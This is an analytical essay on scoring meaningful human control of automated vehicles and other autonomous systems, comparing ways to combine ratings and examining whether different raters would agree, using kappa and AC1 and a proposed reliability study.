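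Suppose the best candidate for tracing in one car scores 3 for understanding and 3 for awareness, while the candidate in another car scores 1 and 4. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first car ranks higher. But suppose the top two levels of the scale are far above the rest, and the evaluator relabels them from 4 and 5 to 8 and 9. The averages are then 3 and 4.5, so the second car ranks higher, even though the order of the levels is the same and no rater has changed her mind. The cascade has an advantage here because it uses only the lowest rating, which is 3 for the first car and 1 for the second under both sets of labels, so its ranking stays the same.

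Using the lowest rating as the overall degree of control still assumes that ratings are comparable across aspects. If a person has a 3 for understanding and a 2 for awareness, awareness is her weak point under this rule. If the instructions for rating understanding had been stricter, she might have received a 1 for it, and understanding would be her weak point instead. The evaluator therefore needs to write the levels so that a 2 for one aspect is about as bad as a 2 for another. Multiplying ratings also requires that a 4 mean twice as much as a 2.

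*Recursive Governance* (2026) rates the autonomy of AI agents on an ordinal scale from 1 to 5 and uses the rating in a model of risk. At level 1, a human approves every action; at level 2, actions go ahead unless a human intervenes in time; at level 3, a human reviews logs daily; at level 4, only exceptions reach a human; and at level 5, nobody reviews individual actions. The order is plausible, but the labels don't establish that moving from level 1 to 2 adds as much risk as moving from level 4 to 5, which would have to be measured. The scale also describes only the procedure, so a system would get the safest rating even if a clerk approved every action without reading it.

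### Can good tracking make up for poor tracing?

The cascade leaves out tracking, so producing a single degree of control would need a further step. In their model of the overtaking car, Calvert and Mecacci added tracking and tracing together, but they acknowledged that the sum was arbitrary. Whether one condition may compensate for the other is a moral question about the purpose of each.

Tracking mainly protects people from harm, because a car that responds to a cyclist's safety is less likely to hit her. Tracing mainly ensures that someone understands the risk and will answer for what happens. Good tracking doesn't give an injured cyclist anyone to hold responsible if the car fails, and an engineer's willingness to take the blame doesn't help the car avoid her. These separate purposes are a strong reason not to let strength in one condition make up for weakness in the other.

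Trade-offs between tracking and tracing are easier to defend once both conditions are adequately met. A manufacturer with a limited budget may then reasonably spend it on better sensors instead of more driver training. The evaluator could therefore set a minimum for each condition and allow trade-offs only above both, but someone would have to justify the minimums.

Combining indicators can also hide conflicts between them. George and colleagues reported drivers' behaviour, ratings and written comments side by side. In their simulator, drivers who reacted later tended to feel more in control. If they had averaged reaction time and felt control into one score, the late drivers' confidence would have offset their delay and hidden the most worrying finding.

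### Options left to the driver

Some measures produce one number without raters. In *A Continuous and Quantitative Metric for the Levels of Automation*, Braun, Flad and Hohmann measure how many options the automation leaves to the human. They wanted a finer measure than the SAE levels, which cannot properly describe a car that driver and software steer at the same time.

They first assign a cost to every change of motion the driver could bring about, such as the effort of pressing a pedal. An option that costs nothing counts as 1, and an impossible one counts as 0. They then calculate how widely the easy options are spread and compare the result with manual driving:

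- Automation = 1 − (spread of options with automation / spread of options by hand)

If the spread is 4 in manual driving and 1 with the automation on, the degree of automation is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Manual driving gives 0, and a system that leaves no choice gives 1.

In their example, a car approaches a stationary one from 150 metres. System A pushes back against the accelerator from 100 metres, starts braking gently at 50 and forces a stop from 30. System B pushes back twice as hard, and system C does the same as B but starts at 130 metres. The average degrees of automation are 0.558 for A, 0.573 for B and 0.637 for C, which matches the intuitive order.

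Braun and colleagues call the method impartial because a computer can carry it out, but people still choose what counts as a cost and which stretch of road to include. System A does nothing before the 100-metre mark, so its average would have halved to 0.28 if the calculation had started at 300 metres instead of 150. The method also averages over the directions in which a car can move, so a car that does all the steering while the driver controls the speed scores 0.5, the same as a car that controls the speed while the driver steers.

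The number could serve as a proxy for operational control, but subtracting it from 1 would not give a measure of meaningful human control. System C takes away the most options, but it does so to avoid a collision, as most drivers and pedestrians would want. Braun and colleagues also leave out how people take in information and decide, because they think these processes are too poorly understood to quantify. The formula therefore excludes understanding and awareness, which are the substance of tracing.

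A second kind of formula assigns causal responsibility to individual members of a group. Douer and Meyer describe one that gives each member 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes that would have made her choice decisive. If three managers all vote to release a car's software and a majority is enough, one colleague would have to switch before any single vote was decisive, so each manager gets 1/2. With five managers, two colleagues would have to switch, so each gets 1/3. Enlarging the committee therefore lowers each member's responsibility under this formula, whereas adding people to the cascade can only help. Douer and Meyer consider the formula of limited use for automation because it applies to one known outcome and leaves out chance.

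### Scores that carry the name of human control

Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, offer a score that they call meaningful human control. It applies to programs that choose and attack computer systems without human approval of each attack. They rate five dimensions from 0 to 1 and add them up with these weights:

| Dimension | Question about the state that deploys the weapon | Weight |
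|---|---|---|
| Understand | Has it documented how the system behaves? | 0.25 |
| Predict | Can it list the targets in advance? | 0.25 |
| Override | Can an operator abort at any moment? | 0.30 |
| Time | How long is there between noticing an action and its becoming irreversible? | 0.10 |
| Audit | Do logs survive that an outside body can review? | 0.10 |

They compare the total with a threshold based on the laws of war, which rises with the probability that a target is civilian. At a probability of 85%, the threshold is 0.875. The eleven state cyber operations they assessed scored between 0.19 and 0.66, and an imaginary, carefully supervised defence system scored 0.91.

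Nayak and colleagues show that their total score can hide a weak component. A weapon with perfect scores on four dimensions and 0.60 for override gets 0.88 and passes, although their standard for override alone is 0.93. They therefore also require a check of every component. The problem is larger for dimensions with small weights. A weapon that scored 0 for time and 1 for everything else would get 0.90. Its operator could abort at any moment but would notice each action only after it became irreversible. A weapon that kept no logs but was otherwise perfect would also get 0.90.

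The weights are illustrative, and the expert panel proposed to set better ones was not convened. The imaginary system comes out ahead under any weighting, because its lowest score on any dimension, 0.85, is higher than the highest score of any real operation, 0.70. Comparisons among the real operations are less secure. NotPetya, a self-spreading program that destroyed data around the world in 2017, gets 0.23 overall, and Triton, an attack on the safety systems of a Saudi petrochemical plant, gets 0.21. If the weight of override drops from 0.30 to 0.15 and the other weights grow in proportion, Triton moves very slightly ahead.

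The score also departs from the theory that Nayak and colleagues cite. They assign understanding and prediction to tracking, and logs to tracing. In the 2018 account, however, understanding the system is half of tracing, and a log cannot replace a person who understands it. None of the score's five dimensions covers whether anyone recognises their own moral responsibility.

Other indices count human involvement against a system. The Agentic Oversight Index in *Avatar Intelligence* (2026) takes the net value that a personal AI agent delivers and subtracts a penalty for the burden of overseeing it, which includes supervision time, how often the user intervenes and how much accountability she carries. This is a reasonable way to measure convenience, but a manager who read "oversight index" as a measure of control would favor whichever of two equally valuable agents people watched less.

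### What a single number is good for

Calvert, Santoni de Sio and their colleagues have practical reasons for wanting numbers. Calvert blames slow progress on autonomous weapons partly on the lack of a clear route from the concept to its application, and values the cascade because it offers "a tangible score". Santoni de Sio and colleagues think numbers let engineers tune a design more finely than verbal judgements do. Douer and Meyer advise caution with their model's values when a real system violates its assumptions, but add that varying the inputs often still reveals useful qualitative facts, such as which design leaves the human with almost no influence.

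However, the Delft group itself remarks that concepts such as responsibility are not meant for quantification and will keep a qualitative element. This could mean only that people have to judge the ratings, in which case a score is still possible, as it is for essays. It could also mean that the aspects of control have no common unit, so a total would not measure an amount of anything. The rules compared above support the second reading, since different formulas give the same driver 1 or 4 out of 5, and the choice between them is partly moral. Santoni de Sio and colleagues seem to waver, first presenting the cascade as giving some quantitative ground to a qualitative assessment and later describing its result as a qualitative score. Its maximum of 5 is also hard to reconcile with Calvert and Mecacci's view that nobody can establish a maximum for meaningful human control.

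Researchers can measure some parts of control in units, such as seconds before a collision or the bits in Douer and Meyer's formula. These parts mostly concern who acts and when. For understanding and moral awareness, researchers can at best produce a defensible ranking, and no study has found how much of either is equivalent to a given number of seconds.

Two designs can often be compared without combining their ratings into a total. If one has higher ratings than the other on some aspects and lower ratings on none, it is better under every sensible rule for combining them. If each is better on some aspect, a total would rank them but hide a choice about priorities that the engineer ought to make openly.

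Using the lowest rating as the final score directs design effort to the weakest aspect, but it gives no credit for partial progress. If a maker raised understanding from 2 to 5 in the dual-mode vehicle while awareness stayed at 2, the final score would remain 2, and a manager who looked only at that score might cancel the training that had worked. Suryana proposes that meaningful human control is "not an end-state" but a principle that should guide design, which is another reason not to stop once a system scores 5.

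When regulation uses a combined score, a pass can change who is responsible. Nayak and colleagues draft treaty language under which a state is responsible for harm caused by its autonomous cyber weapon unless it can show that the weapon's human-control score was above the threshold at deployment and that the harm came from an action outside the weapon's programmed limits. With their weights, a weapon that kept no logs could score above the threshold, and the state could use that score as part of its case for not being responsible.

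## Would two raters give the same system the same score?

If a state can defend itself with a human-control score, its opponents will want to score the weapon too, and they may get a different number. This is a serious problem for measures that depend on somebody's judgement. It is less serious for reaction times and other measures computed from a car's signals, where people differ mainly over the thresholds.

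There appears to be no published test of whether two people would order the same reasons the same way on the proximity scale, or give the same ratings in the evaluation cascade. There are hints that they would not. Two papers that Mecacci co-wrote place a driver's concern for safety at different points on the scale. Suryana and colleagues scored tracking from the Tesla interviews without a second coder. Their count of one-handed drivers was also far lower than Nordhoff and colleagues' count from the same interviews, although the two teams relied on different questions.

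Researchers at Delft have checked agreement between coders at least twice. Their dataset *processed data from expert interviews on reasons and principles* (2025) includes Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, for the coding of interviews with experts on automated vehicles. George and colleagues published agreement figures for their simulator study. Both times, coders sorted what people had said, so neither check shows whether two evaluators would give a system the same score.

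### Two coders and 57 factors

After the last drive, George and colleagues asked participants to describe situations such as those in which they had felt in control or lacked control. One of two coders read all the answers and listed every topic that came up. After merging similar topics, both coders independently marked each topic on the list, such as steering forces that opposed the driver, as present or absent.

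| | Coder 2: present | Coder 2: absent |
|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: present | 38 | 9 |
| Coder 1: absent | 10 | 0 |

They agreed on 38 of 57 factors, or 66.7%. Some of that agreement could be luck, so statisticians subtract the agreement they would expect by chance and divide by the most that could remain:

- Coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when the coders agree only as often as chance predicts. They differ only in how they estimate chance agreement.

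Kappa treats each coder as if they handed out the label "present" at random, but as often as they really used it. Coder 1 used it for 47 factors (82.5%) and coder 2 for 48 (84.2%):

- Chance agreement = 0.825 × 0.842 + 0.175 × 0.158 ≈ 0.722
- Kappa = (0.667 − 0.722) / (1 − 0.722) ≈ −0.20

AC1 needs only the average share of "present", here 83.3%:

- Chance agreement = 2 × 0.833 × 0.167 ≈ 0.278
- AC1 = (0.667 − 0.278) / (1 − 0.278) ≈ 0.54

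Kappa's formula implies that two coders who each say "present" more than 80% of the time would agree on 72% of the factors by chance. The real coders agreed on fewer than that, so kappa makes them look worse than chance. The chance term in AC1 can't exceed 0.5, the rate for two people tossing coins, and it shrinks as one label becomes more dominant. This assumes that a lopsided pattern comes mostly from the cases and not from guessing.

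*High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends AC1 when one outcome accounts for more than 60% of cases, and George and colleagues prefer it for a similar reason. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the usual labels, which call a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 "moderate", don't fit AC1. An AC1 of 0.54 may therefore not mean moderate agreement. Landis and Koch, who proposed the labels, admitted that they were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes.

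Neither coefficient solves the problem of the table's empty cell, the one for factors both coders marked absent. A factor probably got onto the list only because a coder had found it in the answers, so the two had little chance to agree that something was absent. If they had also checked 100 topics that nobody mentioned, such as the colour of the car, and both marked them all absent, raw agreement would be 88%, kappa 0.71 and AC1 0.79, with no change in how they coded the 57 factors.

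When one coder found a factor, the other found it about 80% of the time, and a third of the combined list was found by only one of them. The coders then discussed their disagreements until they reached full consensus, which left 47 factors. This agreement doesn't show that another pair would have arrived at the same 47.

### Hazard ratings in the car industry

Carmakers already rely on expert ratings that resemble those in the cascade. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, engineers rate each hazardous event for severity (how badly it could hurt people), exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability, which is the closest of the three to human control. An event is rated C1 for controllability if at least 99% of drivers or other road users can usually avoid the harm, C2 if at least 90% can, and C3 if fewer can. A lookup table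 turns the three ratings into a safety level, from QM, which adds no special requirements, up through A, B, C and D, the strictest.

Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment*, put 12 functional-safety specialists and engineers into three groups and asked them to rate two events for a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 kilometres an hour. In one the pod drives into a pedestrian or cyclist, and in the other it brakes for no reason. The groups rated both events four times and exchanged members after the first and third rounds. For the last two rounds they had rules that converted speeds, distances and the type of obstacle into ratings for severity and controllability.

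In the first round, the three groups gave each event three different safety levels. In the second, two groups rated the collision C and the third rated it QM, so the same event would have called for either strict development or no special measures. The rules did not help at first, since the groups again gave each event three different levels in the third round. In the last round, all three groups rated the unintended braking A, but they still differed by up to two levels on the collision. Khastgir and colleagues had written no rules for exposure because they expected everyone to give it the top rating, but for the collision, exposure ratings varied more than those for severity or controllability.

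All three groups rated unintended braking A, but two rated its severity S1 and the third rated it S2. In the standard's table, once an event is above QM, raising any rating by one step raises the safety level by one step. The third group must therefore have given a lower rating for exposure or controllability than the other two. Raters can also reach the same final score from different judgements in the cascade, where an evaluator who gave the dual-mode vehicle a 2 for operational control instead of a 5 would still have reached a final score of 2. A test of agreement has to compare the scores for each aspect as well as the final score.

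*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher agreement, about 90%, between two safety engineers who had practised on the definitions and edge cases beforehand. But they were reviewing ratings that industrial workshops had already produced, all for a single malfunction, and it is easier to accept an existing rating than to arrive at the same one independently. The safety levels in the dataset are also skewed, which raises the agreement expected by chance.

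The best evidence that training helps comes from videos of drivers taking over from automation. Naujoks, Wiedemann and colleagues (2018), in *Expert-based controllability assessment of control transitions from automated to manual driving*, developed a scale from 1 (perfect) to 10 (uncontrollable). Raters answer a fixed sequence of questions about whether the car crashed or went out of control, whether anyone was in danger, whether the driver made errors, and whether there were minor imprecisions. The paper reports weighted kappa, which counts close scores as partial agreement. Two papers on very different subjects also report it. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts judged add-on skills for medical research agents without first calibrating their standards. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of security controls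 in AI software from 0 to 3.

| What people rated | Raters | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 45 takeover videos, first version of the scheme | 5 | 0.44 |
| The same 45 videos, revised scheme | 2 of the 5 | 0.88 |
| 66 other takeovers, revised scheme | 3 newly trained | 0.67 |
| 75 skills for medical research agents | 2 | 0.27 |
| 30 security controls | 2 | 0.58 or 0.73 |

The 0.67 is a better guide to what a new user of the takeover scale could expect than the 0.88, which came from two people rating videos they had seen before. The newly trained raters still differed by more than three points on six of the 66 takeovers. The last row has two values because kappa depends on how much credit raters get for nearly agreeing, so a kappa from one study is a poor benchmark for another.

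Expertise alone may not make raters agree much more. In *Influence of Expertise on the Judgment of Controllability*, Galaske, Farid and Bengler had 19 BMW employees with experience of controllability assessments and 33 people with little or no experience of driver assistance rate critical situations in a simulator. The spread of ratings differed significantly between the groups in only one of eight situations, though the experts tended to judge the situations more severely. However, each participant rated their own drive, so some of the spread reflects real differences in what happened to them.

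### Why raters differ

Two people using the cascade on a Level 2 car might rate the driver's understanding 2 and 4 simply because they know different facts. One may have read a crash investigation and know that the cruise control ignores stationary cars at high speed, while the other has only the owner's manual, which omits this. The two security assessors disagreed mostly where documents described a safeguard but the software contained no separate item they could inspect. Raters could disagree about tracing for a similar reason, because a company can describe its training courses without keeping records of who took them. Giving both raters the same evidence would help. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes that engineers record the tests and observer studies behind each controllability class, so that a reviewer can trace the class back to its evidence.

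The raters may also read the scale differently. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) points out that exposure in ISO 26262 can mean how often a situation occurs or what share of driving time it takes up. A driver who spends three seconds a day on a level crossing has high exposure by frequency but very low exposure by time. In the cascade, a 4 for understanding could mean the driver knows the car's main limits, or can predict what it will do somewhere new. Written descriptions of each level and a few practice cases would remove much of this ambiguity.

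Two raters may also disagree because they have different people in mind. If one rates only the driver and the other adds a software engineer, the second may give a higher cascade score. Naujoks and colleagues settled a similar question by instructing raters to judge driver and car together, so a takeover counts as badly controlled even if the car gave the driver no chance. An agreed list of people to rate would settle the question for the cascade.

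Two raters with the same evidence, scale and list of people may still disagree about the car waiting behind the cyclist because only one of them gives weight to the passenger's time. More practice with the scale won't resolve this, and shouldn't, since the dispute is about whose reasons matter. Khastgir and colleagues told participants not to question whether the rules were valid. That is sensible in a test of whether rules are clear, but in an assessment of control it would leave the moral choice to whoever wrote the rules. Recruiting every rater from one company could leave that choice to the company without anyone noticing, since its engineers may agree closely because they share its priorities. High agreement among them would therefore be weaker support for a score than moderate agreement in a mixed panel.

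Instructions can also raise agreement between raters by leaving out part of the concept being rated. Naujoks and colleagues tell raters to judge only what happened, not what would have happened if, say, another car had been there. This makes sense for videos of takeovers. But tracking depends on what a system would do if the reasons were different, so the same instruction would make ratings of tracking more consistent but less valid.

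### A study that would settle it

A research team could recruit nine raters who did not help develop the scale, three each from engineering, ethics and law. *CRAB-H* (2026), a protocol for certifying autonomous systems in healthcare, requires at least three independent evaluators for safety-critical matters. Its main measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which suits ordered scales and any number of raters.

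Each rater would receive the same test results, manuals and interviews with drivers and engineers for 12 systems. They would rate every system in four contexts, such as a motorway by day, a motorway at night, a city street and roadworks. That makes 48 assessments per person, or 16 hours at 20 minutes each. A month later they would repeat 12 of the assessments without seeing their earlier answers, because raters whose own scores change are unlikely to agree with one another.

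Two of the files should describe the same car and differ in one fact, such as whether the manual warns that the car ignores stationary vehicles. If the raters gave both files the same score for understanding, they would be consistent but not sensitive to something that matters. The raters should also score tracking twice, once with a ranking of reasons that the team supplies and once with their own. If they agreed only when using the team's ranking, their disagreement would be about values.

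The team would then estimate how much of the variance in the scores comes from each source. Suppose, with invented numbers, that differences between systems account for a variance of 0.5, differences in raters' strictness for 0.3, differences between contexts for 0.2 and everything else for 1.0. For one rating by one person in one context, the systems account for this share:

- 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 1.0) = 25%

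A single evaluator's score would mostly reflect something other than the system. Averaging over nine raters and four contexts shrinks the other parts, provided that "everything else" is random:

- 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3/9 + 0.2/4 + 1.0/36) ≈ 82%

If every rater scores every system, differences in how strict the raters are don't affect the ranking, but they can decide whether a system passes a threshold. An authority that approves cars would therefore need more raters, or better-trained ones, than an engineer who compares two designs.

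"Everything else" may also contain patterns that the team should not average away. If all nine raters found that a car does well on motorways and badly in cities, the team should report two scores. If the lawyers consistently rated one system higher and the engineers another, the team should report each profession's scores separately, because an average would hide a dispute that the public ought to know about.

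The choice of systems affects the result as much as the choice of raters. If the 12 included a closely supervised metro and a car whose driver could not reach the brakes, almost anyone would rank those two correctly. Including them would raise the coefficients, just as adding 100 topics that nobody mentioned would have raised them for the Delft coders. The systems should be as hard to tell apart as the ones that engineers and authorities have to compare.
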